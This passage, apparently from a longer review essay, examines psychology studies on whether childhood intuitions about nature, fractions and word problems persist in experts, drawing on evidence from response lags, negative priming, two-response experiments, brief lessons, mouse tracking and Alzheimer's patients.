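The teachers' overall speed is weak evidence about the intuition, because adults are faster than preschoolers at almost everything. The lag is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily shrink steadily as people learn. A preschooler who believes that the bigger ball sinks has no competing answer to cause a delay. The lag might therefore grow during the first years of science lessons and shrink later, while accuracy rises throughout.

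Children do show a lag early on. Young and colleagues gave 78 children aged 5 to 12 statements about life and matter. Intuition and science agree on some of these, such as "tigers need nutrients", and conflict on others, such as "bacteria need nutrients". When the two conflicted, the children were about 18 percentage points less accurate, and their correct answers took 0.28 seconds longer. A fair account of how teaching affects the buoyancy intuition would therefore compare both the lag and the errors at each age.

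In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, Potvin (2017) argues that expertise requires people only to inhibit a misconception, not to eliminate or restructure it. He claims that only a surviving misconception can explain slow correct answers, which is too strong because many other things can slow an answer. But his account fits the teachers' results. He holds that learning changes which idea prevails but leaves both in place, so accuracy can improve a great deal while some delay remains.

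### Comparing fractions

In mathematics, the conflict appears as "natural number bias", the habit of treating fractions like whole numbers, which makes 1/4 seem larger than 1/3. Obersteiner, Van Hoof and colleagues note in *Who can escape the natural number bias in rational number tasks?* (2016) that it can mislead educated adults as well as children. Shtulman and Harrington's older adults also showed their longest lag on fractions, at over two seconds, but most of those adults had no special training in mathematics.

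*The natural number bias and magnitude representation in fraction comparison* (2013) describes a test of expert mathematicians. *When masters of abstraction run into a concrete wall* (Gros, Sander and Thibaut, 2019) lists it among the studies that have "hinted at biases slowing down experts" within their own field. This slowing is a much weaker effect than the children's mistake.

Fractions have an advantage over statements about nature, because an experimenter can calculate how far apart two of them are. 1/3 and 1/4 differ by 1/12, and so do 8/12 and 7/12. In the second pair, the larger whole number belongs to the larger fraction, so the intuition gives the right answer. If people are slower on the first pair, the size of the difference can't be the reason. Shtulman and Valcarcel's fraction statements lacked this control.

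How much the bias matters should also depend on how a person solves the problem. With 1/4 and 1/3, the numerators are the same, so comparing the denominators seems to be enough. With 5/9 and 7/13, both whole numbers are larger in the second fraction, but a mathematician is unlikely to rely on that. Multiplying crosswise gives 5 × 13 = 65 and 7 × 9 = 63, so 5/9 is slightly larger. By the time someone has worked this out, any initial pull towards 7/13 may have faded. An expert who still has the intuition could therefore be slowed by it on simple pairs but not on harder ones, where the method bypasses it.

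### Negative priming

A lag on an incongruent item could always mean that the item was simply harder. Negative priming tests partly avoid this problem by measuring how long people take on the next item, which is easy.

In word problems, many people follow a rough rule that "more" means add and "less" means subtract. In *Problems with word problems*, written for the Psychonomic Society, Lisa Fazio describes a problem in which gas costs $1.13 a gallon at one station, which is "5 cents less" than at another, and students must find the cost of five gallons at the other station. They need to add the 5 cents, but "less" suggests subtracting. College students were 16 times more likely to make a mistake with this wording than when the problem said that the other station charged 5 cents more.

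Suppose a person reads that Ann has 20 stamps, 5 more than Tom, and must say how many Tom has. The rule "add when the problem says 'more'" gives 25, but the answer is 15. To get it right, the person may have to suppress the rule. In the next problem, Ann has 20 stamps and Tom has 5 more than Ann. Now the rule gives the right answer, 25. If the person has just suppressed the rule, they should need a little longer to use it again, and so solve this easy problem more slowly than usual.

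To measure the effect, the experimenter also gives the easy problem after a neutral one that doesn't involve the rule. If people took 2.1 seconds on it after the conflicting problem and 2.0 seconds after the neutral one, the negative priming effect would be 0.1 seconds. Because the easy problem is the same in both cases, its difficulty can't explain the difference.

Lubin, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Expertise, inhibitory control and arithmetic word problems*, used this method with mathematics experts. According to Allaire-Duquette and colleagues' summary, experts also had to inhibit naive ideas to solve arithmetic word problems, but they showed a smaller negative priming effect than non-experts. Years of mathematics seem to have weakened the effect.

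The smaller effect has two plausible explanations. Experts may be less inclined to use the rule, so they have less to suppress. Or they may suppress it equally strongly but recover faster, just as they do most arithmetic faster. A difference in milliseconds can shrink only because all responses are faster, so it would help to know whether the effect also shrank as a share of each group's usual response time.

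Negative priming could also have causes other than suppression. People may slow down after any tricky problem, or lose time when they switch from subtracting to adding. A good neutral problem would therefore have to be as hard as the conflicting one and require the same operation. Even then, the easy problem might remind people that the rule had not worked on the previous problem, and they might check it before using it again. This caution would slow them down without any lasting suppression.

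The rule about "more" and "less" probably also comes from school exercises, where it usually works. Houdé and Borst (2014), in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, blame adults' biases on "overlearned strategies" as well as illogical intuitions. A classroom shortcut is not an intuitive theory, so negative priming in mathematicians supports the general idea that experts suppress tempting answers, but is weaker evidence about what happens to childhood beliefs about nature.

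### Experts who miss that 14 − 2 = 12

Gros and colleagues found that very able mathematics students can reject a correct subtraction even when they have plenty of time. In one of their problems, Paul has 14 marbles, some red and some blue. Jolene has as many blue marbles as Paul, and two fewer green marbles than he has red ones. How many marbles does Jolene have?

The problem doesn't give the number of red or blue marbles, but you don't need either. If Paul has *r* red and *b* blue marbles, then *r* + *b* = 14. Jolene has *b* blue marbles and *r* − 2 green ones, so she has *r* + *b* − 2 = 14 − 2 = 12 marbles.

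Another problem has the same structure. Katherine takes the elevator from the gym's floor to the 14th floor. Yohan starts on the same floor and goes up two fewer floors. He obviously arrives at the 12th floor, and few people would try to work out which floor the gym is on.

Gros and colleagues attribute the difference to what people know about marbles and elevators. Marbles form collections, so people think of a total made of parts and try to work out each part. Floors lie along a line, so people think of a starting point and a movement, and they see at once that two floors fewer means ending two floors lower. In these problems, prices and weights work like marbles, and heights and times of day work like floors.

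Each person judged three solvable problems of each kind, mixed with an equal number of problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. For each problem, they either accepted the solution shown on the screen, such as "14 − 2 = 12", or answered that there was not enough information. The instructions were to answer quickly but put accuracy first.

| Participants | Correct on floor-type problems | Correct on marble-type problems | Average time, floor-type | Average time, marble-type |
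|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 university-educated adults | 81% | 47% | 26.85 seconds | 34.05 seconds |
| 25 experts | 95% | 76% | 19.45 seconds | 26.58 seconds |

The times are for correct answers only. The experts had passed the entrance exam for the science section of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which admits about 2% of candidates. Their average age was under 24, so they were outstanding students but not yet experienced mathematicians. Together, they still rejected the correct solution to 18 of 75 marble-type problems, compared with 4 of 75 floor-type problems.

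Nine of the 25 experts made no mistakes on the solvable problems, compared with about one in eight of the other adults. Expertise clearly helps, and the claim that experts fail at subtraction does not apply to about a third of them.

It is less clear that expertise shrinks the effect of the story. The gap in accuracy was 35 points for the ordinary adults and 19 for the experts, and Fazio concludes that it was smaller for the experts. But the experts were close to the maximum on floor-type problems. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.9 times higher on floor-type problems than on marble-type ones for the ordinary adults, and about 5.6 times for the experts. The experts' figure is imprecise because they made so few mistakes on floor-type problems, but it doesn't suggest a smaller effect. Gros and colleagues tested whether experts were more accurate overall, not whether the story affected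 them less.

The lag was also nearly the same in both groups, at 7.2 seconds for the ordinary adults and 7.1 for the experts, although the experts were faster on both kinds of problem. The comparison counts only correct answers, which may be slightly unfair to the experts because more than half of the ordinary adults' marble-type answers were wrong.

The marble-type problems don't seem to be harder to understand in general. In earlier work, Gros and colleagues gave adults versions that included the missing number, and the adults did about equally well on both kinds of problem. But with that number, people can solve the marble problem by working out each part in turn, reaching 12 in three steps. These results show that people can follow both stories, but not that the one-step solution is equally easy to see in both.

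Some experts may also have rejected the marble-type problems because they were used to checking for missing information. A problem that mentions red marbles but never gives their number looks incomplete. The published analysis covers only the solvable problems, so it can't distinguish failing to see the solution from being more willing to answer "not enough information" about marbles. Comparing how well people rejected the unsolvable problems of each kind would help to do so.

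A lag of seven seconds is also much longer than the fractions of a second that biologists and physicists needed. It's hard to believe that holding back a single impulse takes that long. Gros and colleagues suggest that people first picture the problem as a set of parts, reach a dead end and then have to picture it differently. The first picture isn't false, because marbles do form collections. So experts can be slower and less accurate on certain problems without having a misconception, even though researchers have treated this pattern as a sign that one survives.

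### What practice might change

Extra time helps a person who notices a conflict and waits for it to pass. It helps less when the problem looks unsolvable, because nothing prompts the person to look again. This may be why the experts in Paris made so many mistakes even without a deadline, whereas someone who briefly thinks of the wrong answer to a fraction problem can usually correct it.

Practice could reduce a conflict in several ways. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that experts may meet the scientific idea so often that the naive one becomes weaker by comparison. Experts may also get better at inhibition, or the scientific answer may itself become intuitive. Any of these could explain why teachers are better at judging which ball floats and why mathematicians show less negative priming, but none easily explains why the physicists had a larger lag in physics than in biology, unless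 their physics statements were harder.

Like the biologists, the teachers and mathematicians may have been better than average at such problems before they had any practice. A stronger test would follow new teachers through their first years in the classroom and measure their lag each year on floating and sinking, which they teach, and on a topic they don't teach. If only the lag on floating and sinking shrank, practice would be the likely reason.

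## Attempts to make the scientific answer come first

To test whether a lag can shrink, researchers can change what people have just seen or learned and then time them again, which is quicker than following new teachers for years. Shtulman and Young (2024) tried this twice with undergraduates in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, once with pictures and once with a short lesson.

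A student who reads "clouds have weight" may be tempted to answer "false", because clouds float and nobody has felt the weight of one. Shtulman and Young considered two ways the student might improve. In the first, which they call bypassing the conflict, a picture or lesson brings the scientific meaning of "weight" to mind first, so the temptation never arises. The student should then become both more accurate and faster. In the second, which they call resolving the conflict, both answers still come to mind, but the student gets better at choosing the right one. Accuracy should then rise, but the choice would still take extra time.

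### Pictures between the statements

In the first experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter, in blocks of 80 that shared a phrase such as "has weight". Between statements, some students saw a scientific image for two seconds, some saw an everyday photograph, and the rest saw only a small cross. For weight, the scientific images were diagrams with a downward arrow representing the force, and the photographs showed barbells, dumbbells and scales.

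*Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, an earlier report of the same experiment, reports overall accuracy of 88% with scientific images, 86% with no images and 84% with everyday photographs. The images did not affect how fast students answered overall.

These differences are small and may have had little to do with intuition. If the diagrams helped students deal with a conflict, they should have helped mainly on incongruent statements, but the benefit was not significantly larger there than on congruent ones. Perhaps the diagrams made students take the test more seriously. Shtulman and Young reply that everyday photographs should then have made students more careless than no images did, and they didn't. That reply is weak because a photograph of a dumbbell doesn't give anyone a reason to be careless.

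The two reports also differ on the students who saw no images. In the 2024 analysis, these students did worse than those who saw scientific images and about as well as those who saw photographs. Shtulman and Young conclude that people interpret the statements intuitively by default, so the photographs had no further effect. In *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas*, the students without images fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* concludes that everyday images do harm, and suggests that teachers' analogies with everyday life might too. Both conclusions rest on the same 100 students. Both analyses found that students did better with scientific images than with everyday photographs, so that is the safest result.

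The lags are also puzzling. Students took 0.12 seconds longer on average to judge incongruent statements correctly than congruent ones. The lag was 0.14 seconds without images and only 0.10 with everyday photographs, although the photographs were supposed to encourage the intuitive answer. Shtulman and Young suggest that students without images deliberated longer because they had no hint about which meaning of a word to use. The difference could also be chance, since the effect of images on the lag was only just significant in the 2024 analysis (p = 0.033) and not significant in the earlier one (p = 0.061).

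### A seven-minute lesson

The second experiment tried a stronger intervention, a seven-minute lesson. Each of 138 students judged 240 statements, half about life and half about matter, then took a lesson on one of the two subjects and judged 240 more. The untaught subject served as a control, because any improvement there must have come from practice with the test.

The lesson on life explained that all living things need energy and nutrients, grow, reproduce and react to their surroundings. It then gave counterexamples to the belief that living things are those that move by themselves. Algae are alive but don't seem to move by themselves, while comets seem to but aren't alive. The lesson on matter did the same for the belief that matter is whatever people can see or feel. The students had evidently paid attention, since 85% of them correctly answered all eight questions in a quiz on the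 lesson.

The statements after the lesson applied the same phrases to new things, so students could not just repeat their earlier answers from memory. Half the students saw one set of things first and half saw the other first, in case one set was easier.

The students' accuracy on incongruent statements rose from 81% to 92% in the subject they had studied. The accuracy gap between congruent and incongruent statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The gap did not shrink in the other subject, so practice can't explain the improvement.

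The lag also fell, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell about as much in the subject the students had not studied. It had already been shrinking during the first half of the test, before any lesson, which suggests that students were just getting used to the task. Shtulman and Young calculate that the data are about 250 times more probable if the lesson had no effect on the lag than if it had one. That figure depends on how large an effect they assumed the lesson might have, but the data show no sign of an effect.

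Young and Shtulman found the same pattern when they gave a similar lesson to 142 children aged 5 to 12. The children's accuracy on incongruent statements rose by about nine percentage points in the subject they had studied, while their answers sped up about equally in both subjects. Children who did well on brain-teasers with tempting wrong answers gained the most accuracy, even after the researchers allowed for age.

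### What accuracy without speed suggests

Shtulman and Young conclude that the lesson helped students resolve the conflict but not bypass it. After the lesson, students usually judged things like clouds correctly, but they still took a tenth of a second longer over them than over things like bricks. Students who no longer felt tempted to say that clouds have no weight should have judged both almost equally quickly, so something was still slowing them down.

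The lag doesn't show what that something was. The scientific answer may take more steps, as with the statement about cold pennies. To judge "dust has weight", a student has to remember that all matter has weight and check that dust is matter, whether or not an old belief is still active.

The researchers timed only correct answers, which could have hidden a real improvement in speed because the lesson changed which answers were correct. For every 100 incongruent statements in the subject they had studied, students got about 81 right before the lesson and 92 after it. The 11 extra correct answers probably came from harder statements. If they took half a second longer than the other 81, they would raise the average time by about 60 milliseconds, enough to cancel out a gain in speed on the easier statements.

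Shtulman and Young report that including wrong answers made no difference, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. A student might quickly and wrongly deny that dust has weight before the lesson, then slowly and correctly accept a similar statement after it. That student would look slower even if every other answer had become faster. Looking only at statements that nearly everyone got right before the lesson would better test whether those answers sped up.

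Some of the gain in accuracy may also have come from learning how the experimenters use words. The lesson on matter gave lightning as an example of something visible but not material. A student who thinks of lightning as a channel of very hot, glowing air has a scientific reason to disagree. After the lesson, that student would know which answer the experimenters wanted, without having overcome any intuition.

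The lesson also lasted only seven minutes. Speed may depend on repetition, as it does with multiplication tables, and one explanation of a rule offers hardly any. The experiment is good evidence that a brief lesson can reduce errors without reducing the lag, but much weaker evidence that nothing could reduce it. Still, the physicists and chemistry professors had far more practice and also showed a lag.

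### Two answers to the same question

Research on reasoning puzzles suggests that training can change even a person's first answer. It uses the two-response method, in which people answer every question twice. They give the first answer against a deadline while trying to remember a pattern, such as four crosses in a three-by-three grid. The deadline and the memory task limit the time and mental capacity they have for careful thought. Then the question appears again, and they can take as long as they like.

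The method tests the common assumption that, when a question has a tempting wrong answer, people get it right only by noticing and correcting a wrong first impulse. If that were true, people who end up with the right answer should nearly always have given the wrong one first.

In one such experiment, 101 adults recruited online solved puzzles about groups of people. In a typical puzzle, a group contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and one member picked at random is brave. Is this person more likely to be a businessman or a fireman? Many people choose "fireman" because the description fits, but businessmen outnumber firemen by 249 to 1. Even if a fireman were ten times as likely as a businessman to be brave, the odds would still be about 25 to 1 that the person is a businessman.

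About half of the participants then worked through three more puzzles and read a short explanation after each. Each explanation gave the right answer, the tempting wrong answer and the reason it was wrong. The rest did the same three puzzles without explanations.

The trained group got 27% of their first answers right before the explanations and about 75% afterwards. The other group improved only from 40% to 46%. The deadline was three seconds throughout. In the trained group, cases where both the first answer and the answer on reflection were right rose by 48 percentage points, while cases where only the second was right became less common. This means the training didn't work mainly by teaching people to correct themselves.

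The improvement also lasted at least two months. When 34 of the 50 trained people came back after that time, 59% of their first answers were right, compared with 28% before the training. A second experiment, with a different kind of probability puzzle and a five-second deadline, produced a similar gain. The training did not carry over to other kinds of puzzle in either experiment.

This need not contradict the result with science statements, even though the right answer now seems to come first, because the two experiments measured different things. A person who was tempted by "fireman" for half a second and then rejected it could still answer "businessman" within three seconds, and this would count as a correct first answer. Such a test could not detect a lag of a tenth of a second.

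The science students answered faster than any of these deadlines required. They took about a second to judge an incongruent statement correctly, partly because the statements were short. If a correct answer within three seconds counts as intuitive, most of their answers after the lesson might have qualified, although nobody gave them a pattern to remember. So training could produce correct first answers in both experiments without removing the conflict in either.

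A single rule, "choose the larger group", also solves every puzzle of the kind about businessmen and firemen, so a trained person hardly needs to consider the description. Students have no such shortcut for science statements. To judge whether rainbows take up space, they have to work out what a rainbow is, and a seven-minute lesson can't cover every possible example.

### Moses and the ark

Trivia questions are a closer comparison, because they depend on knowledge people already have. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) used the two-response method to study questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take onto the ark?" Most people say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this failure to notice a wrong word a semantic illusion.

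In the first experiment, 100 Americans each answered 20 questions, half of which contained a wrong word. For the question about Moses, they could choose "two", "three", "don't know" or the correct answer, "This question can't be answered in this form". They had five seconds to give their first answer. A second experiment, with another 100 people, had a four-second deadline and a harder pattern.

| Questions | First answers correct | Second answers correct |
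|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, five seconds | 20% | 36% |
| Wrong word, four seconds | 13% | 34% |
| No wrong word, five seconds | 89% | 92% |
| No wrong word, four seconds | 86% | 91% |

In the first experiment, when people ended up with the right answer to a question containing a wrong word, the average person had already given that answer the first time in 46% of cases. Beucler and colleagues conclude that people don't always need to deliberate to avoid the illusion. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since people did well on the ordinary questions and most of their mistakes were the tempting answer.

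The harder conditions of the second experiment weaken this conclusion somewhat. The share of correct first answers fell by about a third, while second answers were almost as accurate as before. Some of the correct first answers in the first experiment may therefore have involved a little careful thought that was possible in five seconds but not in four. But 13% of first answers were still right, so careful thought doesn't seem necessary in every case.

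In the first experiment, these correct first answers took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 seconds for first answers of all kinds. This comparison is rough, because people may need longer to choose "This question can't be answered in this form" than a single word. Still, a person's first answer can be slow, as the science students' lag would lead us to expect.

People who fell for the illusion were less confident than people who answered ordinary questions correctly (72% compared with 90%). Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that those who fell for it had partly noticed the problem. However, most of the doubt came from people who later corrected themselves. Those who answered wrongly both times were only slightly less confident than people who got ordinary questions right, and this difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out "don't know" answers.

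Nobody grows up believing that Moses built the ark, but people can miss the wrong name in the question because Moses and Noah are similar figures. They are much less likely to be fooled if the question mentions Nixon. People can therefore feel torn between two answers without having an intuitive theory, which makes it harder to treat every sign of conflict as a trace of a childhood theory.

Schoenmakers and De Neys (2026), in *From Knowledge to Intuition*, describe a project that would test this directly by applying the two-response method to counterintuitive science statements. They plan to examine how often first answers are right, whether this depends on the age at which people learn a concept, and how it changes with development. Their conference abstract reports no results. As with the puzzles, correct first answers alone would not show that people can bypass the conflict. The researchers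 would also need to know whether first answers to incongruent statements come as quickly as those to congruent ones.

### Extra time and warnings

If people need time to resolve a conflict, making them wait before they answer might prevent errors. Most of the lags on science statements were under a second, so a wait of a second or two should be enough for a slower scientific answer to come to mind, if it does so by itself. The wait could help people who rush because an experimenter has told them to be quick. Kelemen and colleagues found that physical scientists accepted about half as many purpose explanations without a time limit, so time clearly matters to people who know the science.

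Extra time helps people much less when they don't suspect that anything is wrong. In the first experiment on trivia questions, people could think for as long as they liked before their second answer, yet they corrected only about one in five of their first mistakes on questions with a wrong word. They gave a wrong answer both times to 63% of these questions. Some may have repeated their first answer without rereading the question, though forcing them to wait wouldn't necessarily have made them reread it. The people who changed their answers had been less confident in them to begin with, so they already had a reason to look again.

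A warning could supply that reason, and the participants in the trivia experiments received one. The instructions told them that some questions were impossible to answer and explained an example about a son whom Barack Obama doesn't have. They still fell for most of the questions that contained a wrong word. A general warning was plainly not enough, though the experiments can't show how much it helped because every participant received it.

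More specific advice seems to work better. The lesson on life was in effect a warning that some things are alive without moving and others move without being alive. It reduced errors about life but not about matter. The explanations of the probability puzzles also identified the tempting answer, and helped only with the kind of puzzle they described. In both cases people also learned how to find the right answer, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement.

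Warnings could also do harm by making people expect a trick and doubt answers that are both obvious and correct, such as that bricks have weight. This did not happen with the probability puzzles. When the description and the numbers pointed to the same answer, people chose it about 96% of the time even on their hurried first attempt.

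## Whether the old belief is suppressed, replaced or only associated

A short lesson made students more accurate about clouds and algae but didn't shorten their lag, so missing knowledge can't be the whole reason people are slow on incongruent statements. Experts are slow on them too. Psychologists explain the delay in several ways, and they disagree about whether the childhood belief is still there.

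### The experts compared

| Experts | What they judged | Time allowed | Accuracy gap | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology professors | Whether words name living things | Words in quick succession | Worse on plants than animals | Slower on plants than animals |
| 80 physical scientists | False purpose explanations | 3.2 seconds or no limit | 14 points (29% accepted at speed, 15% without a limit) | Errors only |
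| 10 science professors | Statements from ten fields | No limit | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| 17 chemistry professors | Statements about chemistry | Up to 10 seconds | 25 points | 0.57 seconds |
| 25 physicists | Statements about physics | Up to 10 seconds | 16 points | 0.64 seconds |
| The same physicists | Statements about biology | Up to 10 seconds | 13 points | 0.27 seconds |
| 25 elite mathematics students | Subtraction stories | No limit | 19 points | 7.1 seconds |

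The gap for the physical scientists isn't comparable with the others because it is the difference between hurried and unhurried people on the same sentences, while the other rows compare the same people on easier and harder questions.

Errors and delays don't rise in proportion across the groups. The chemistry professors' accuracy gap was almost three times that of the science professors, but their lag was only about a tenth of a second longer. The groups judged different statements, which probably explains much of this. None of these studies measured the same experts' lag without a deadline and their errors under a strict one, so we don't know whether the experts who hesitate longest also make the most mistakes when hurried.

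### What each account predicts

On the replacement view, a biologist should judge a fern as quickly as a frog, provided that the two words are equally easy.

Popular writers on the expert studies usually assume that people think of the intuitive answer at once, then suppress it through slower thinking and replace it with the scientific answer. If this is right, the intuitive answer should affect people earlier than the scientific one. Their fastest answers to incongruent statements should mostly be wrong, and people with better inhibition should make fewer mistakes.

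Both answers could instead become active at about the same time and compete. This parallel account also predicts a lag, because choosing takes longer when the answers disagree, but it predicts no early period in which only intuition has influence. One answer might still suppress the other, but the scientific answer could also win without suppression, just by being stronger.

The lag may come from associations between words rather than from an old belief. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, point out that most people accept the statement "cows drink milk", although cows drink water. People accept it because they associate the two words, not because they have a theory that cows drink milk. They may likewise associate "alive" more strongly with "tiger" than with "mushroom". On this account, the lag should depend on how strongly the words in a statement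 are associated.

The physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa argues that intuitive physics is a collection of many small, loosely connected ideas, such as "closer means stronger", rather than a theory. In this "knowledge in pieces" account, each situation brings some of the ideas to mind. Someone who thinks that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun may be using "closer means stronger", which works well for campfires, without having a wrong theory of the solar system. If diSessa is right, experts should hesitate over some statements that conflict with intuition and not others. A physicist might hesitate over "coats produce heat" but not over "ice has heat", because only the first brings a misleading idea to mind.

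Shtulman and Harrington doubt that diSessa's account fits experts, because experts' beliefs should have become consistent as they learned science. But an intuitive idea can survive because it is useful in other situations. A physicist still needs "closer means stronger" to decide where to sit by a fire, and diSessa expects experts to keep such ideas and learn when to apply them.

A better test would check whether people who are slow on one concept in a field are also slow on the others. People who are slow on coats should also be slow on ice if both judgements come from a single theory of heat, but not necessarily if they come from separate pieces of knowledge. This is feasible, at least for judgements about life, because Rissman and Liu found that a person's gap between animals and plants hardly changes from one session to the next.

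### Which answer comes first

In *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially or in parallel?*, Feeney and Travers tracked computer mouse movements to test whether intuitive theories come to mind before scientific ones. In such experiments, people move a cursor to one of two answers. The cursor often curves towards a tempting answer on its way to the chosen one, and the timing of the curve suggests roughly when the temptation began.

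Feeney and Travers asked participants 200 questions from ten fields, and independently varied whether intuitive and scientific theories supported an answer. They could therefore compare answers that both theories supported with answers that only one supported, and see when each theory began to influence participants' hand movements. Participants were slower when the theories disagreed, as usual. But intuitive theories did not influence their movements any earlier than scientific theories did, and Feeney and Travers conclude that people access the two in parallel.

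This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people think of the intuitive answer first and correct it afterwards. But it is only one experiment, which Feeney and Travers describe in a one-page conference summary without figures, so it's hard to know how small a head start for the intuitive answer they could have detected. People may also do much of their thinking before they move the mouse. And because the result concerns only timing, it doesn't rule out that people have to suppress one of two answers that come to mind together.

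Research on reasoning gives a more general argument against the override account. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), the psychologist Wim De Neys accepts the popular distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, but rejects the assumption that some answers can come only from slow thinking. He calls this assumption exclusivity.

One of his examples is a choice between a tray of 10 marbles, of which 1 is red, and a tray of 100, of which 9 are red. A person who wants to draw a red marble should choose the small tray, where the chance is 10% rather than 9%, but many people prefer the tray with more red marbles. According to the usual explanation, people intuitively compare only the numbers of red marbles, and they need slow thinking to compare proportions.

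De Neys argues that exclusivity makes it hard to explain why anyone starts to think slowly. If fast thinking produces only the tempting answer, the person has nothing to compare it with and so no reason to doubt it. If they need the correct answer to notice a conflict, they must already have done the slow thinking that the conflict was supposed to trigger. He proposes instead that both answers can come to mind intuitively, and that people deliberate when neither is clearly stronger. If this applies to experts, "plants are alive" is itself an intuition for a biologist and competes with an older one.

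De Neys acknowledges some evidence for the traditional theory. People who give the supposedly deliberate answer tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and in many experiments time pressure made that answer rarer. But several large attempts to repeat such results failed, and the remaining effects look small. In one analysis of many studies of cooperation, limiting people's deliberation increased generous choices by only about 3%.

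Defenders of the traditional theory can also reply that a correct answer within a few seconds may include some quick deliberation. This is a fair objection to the two-response experiments, where fewer first answers were right when people had four seconds instead of five. They can add that people may have practised a problem until the right answer became automatic, which the theory always allowed. That defends the theory but makes it less useful here, because experts are the most likely to have had such practice. If a biologist's scientific answer is automatic, a lag can't come from waiting for slow thinking to supply it.

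### Theories or words that go together

Shtulman and Legare tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from intuitive theories and how much from word association. They asked 134 undergraduates to judge 400 statements each about life and matter. Each statement paired a phrase such as "has DNA" or "has weight" with one item from a long list.

To measure association, the researchers searched a database of millions of English-language documents. For each thing, they calculated what share of the documents that mentioned it also contained the main word of the phrase. To measure how well each thing fitted the intuitive theory of life, they asked students to rate from 1 to 5 whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For matter, students rated whether they could see, feel and lift it. These examples are for the phrase "is alive":

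| Thing | Documents that also contain "alive" | Average rating | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 0.81% | 4.9 | 100% | 860 milliseconds |
| Petunias | 0.76% | 3.5 | 89% | 1,064 milliseconds |
| Grass | 0.52% | 2.8 | 88% | 824 milliseconds |
| Fire | 0.61% | 2.2 | 77% | 1,191 milliseconds |
| Tables | 0.18% | 1.1 | 100% | 903 milliseconds |

Documents about petunias contain the word "alive" almost as often as documents about owls do, so word association can't easily explain why students had more trouble with petunias. Students rated petunias as much less animal-like than owls, which can explain the difference.

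Across all the statements, the ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% in speed, while word association explained 10% and 5%, respectively. Each measure explained nearly as much when Shtulman and Legare controlled for the other. They conclude that intuitive theories are the main cause of the conflict and that associations contribute a little.

Association may explain even less than these figures suggest. Shtulman and Legare averaged squared correlations, which are never negative, so the average would be above zero even if the measures were unrelated. With 40 statements in each correlation, chance alone would produce an average of about 2.6%, roughly half of what association explained for speed.

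However, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the ratings came from the same students who judged the statements, while the documents came from thousands of strangers and were more formal than ordinary speech. Word counts also miss many associations. Shtulman and Legare note that people link firemen with policemen even though stories about one needn't mention the other. They acknowledge that a better measure of association might explain more, but such a measure might also pick up some of what people believe.

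More seriously, the ratings separate animals from plants, so anything that makes plants harder than animals, including unfamiliarity, would make the ratings look like a good predictor. To show that the intuitive theory matters, researchers could check whether people are quicker to accept the plants that seem more like animals. The paper lists four plants. Students rated petunias highest and were slowest to accept them, and rated grass lowest and were quickest to accept it, which is the opposite of the expected pattern. Four examples chosen as illustrations prove very little, but researchers could easily run the same check on all the plants.

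Shtulman and Legare also consider whether the students were in conflict at all. Someone who reads "air has weight" may know that "weight" can mean heaviness in the hand or the pull of gravity on a mass, and may need a moment to decide which meaning is intended. They reply that scientists show the same delay after a lifetime of using the scientific meaning, and so do students who have just learned which meaning to use. The evidence from students is stronger, because scientists also know both meanings and use the everyday one at home, so the ambiguity could delay them too.

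People may rely more on associations and less on theories under time pressure. Shtulman and Legare describe a 2014 experiment in which Bright and Feeney asked people to judge arguments such as "mice have a certain disease, therefore squirrels have it". People's judgements depended more on how strongly they associated the two animals when they had to hurry, and more on whether the animals belonged to the same biological group when they could take their time. Because Shtulman and Legare set no deadline, their results might understate how much association contributes to experts' errors under time pressure.

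### People who are good at holding back

If people have to suppress an intuition to answer correctly, those with better inhibitory control should do better on incongruent statements. Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, with 90 pupils aged 11 to 15 at an English school. The pupils judged statements about common misconceptions, such as that heavier objects fall faster, and matched statements that involved no misconception, such as one about whether unsupported objects fall.

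The participants also took two inhibition tests. In one, they pressed a key for frequent signals and had to stop themselves when a rare one appeared. In the other, a numerical version of the Stroop task, they had to ignore the more noticeable of two conflicting pieces of information. The researchers controlled for age, general ability and performance on the matched statements.

Pupils who were better at ignoring conflicting information got more of the misconception statements right, which fits the suppression account. Pupils who were better at stopping a key press took longer over these statements. So a person who answers more slowly than others may have better control rather than a stronger intuition.

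The results are correlations across people, so they don't show that anyone suppresses a belief while answering. A careful pupil might avoid pressing the wrong key and also reread a puzzling statement, without suppressing any belief about falling objects. Earlier findings are also mixed. Brookman-Byrne and colleagues cite several studies that found no relationship between inhibition and science performance in children aged 11 to 13. Among the Chinese students who judged explanations that appeal to purpose, Stroop scores were unrelated to how many explanations they accepted. Negative priming studies give somewhat better evidence that people hold back a tempting answer, but mainly for rules they learned in arithmetic lessons.

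### Alzheimer's patients and the return of childhood answers

Some of the best evidence against replacement comes from people who are losing knowledge. Zaitchik and Solomon (2008) asked people with Alzheimer's disease what it means for something to be alive. As Shtulman and Harrington describe the study, the patients were more likely to mention movement than eating, breathing or growing, whereas healthy people of the same age tended to mention only the biological properties. When asked for examples of living things, the patients almost always named animals and rarely plants. They also tended to judge that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not.

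Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) found a similar pattern with explanations that appeal to purpose. Patients with Alzheimer's disease were more likely than healthy older adults to accept that rain exists "so that plants and animals have water for drinking and growing", and to prefer such explanations to mechanistic ones. The patients had no deadline in either study, so time pressure can't explain their answers.

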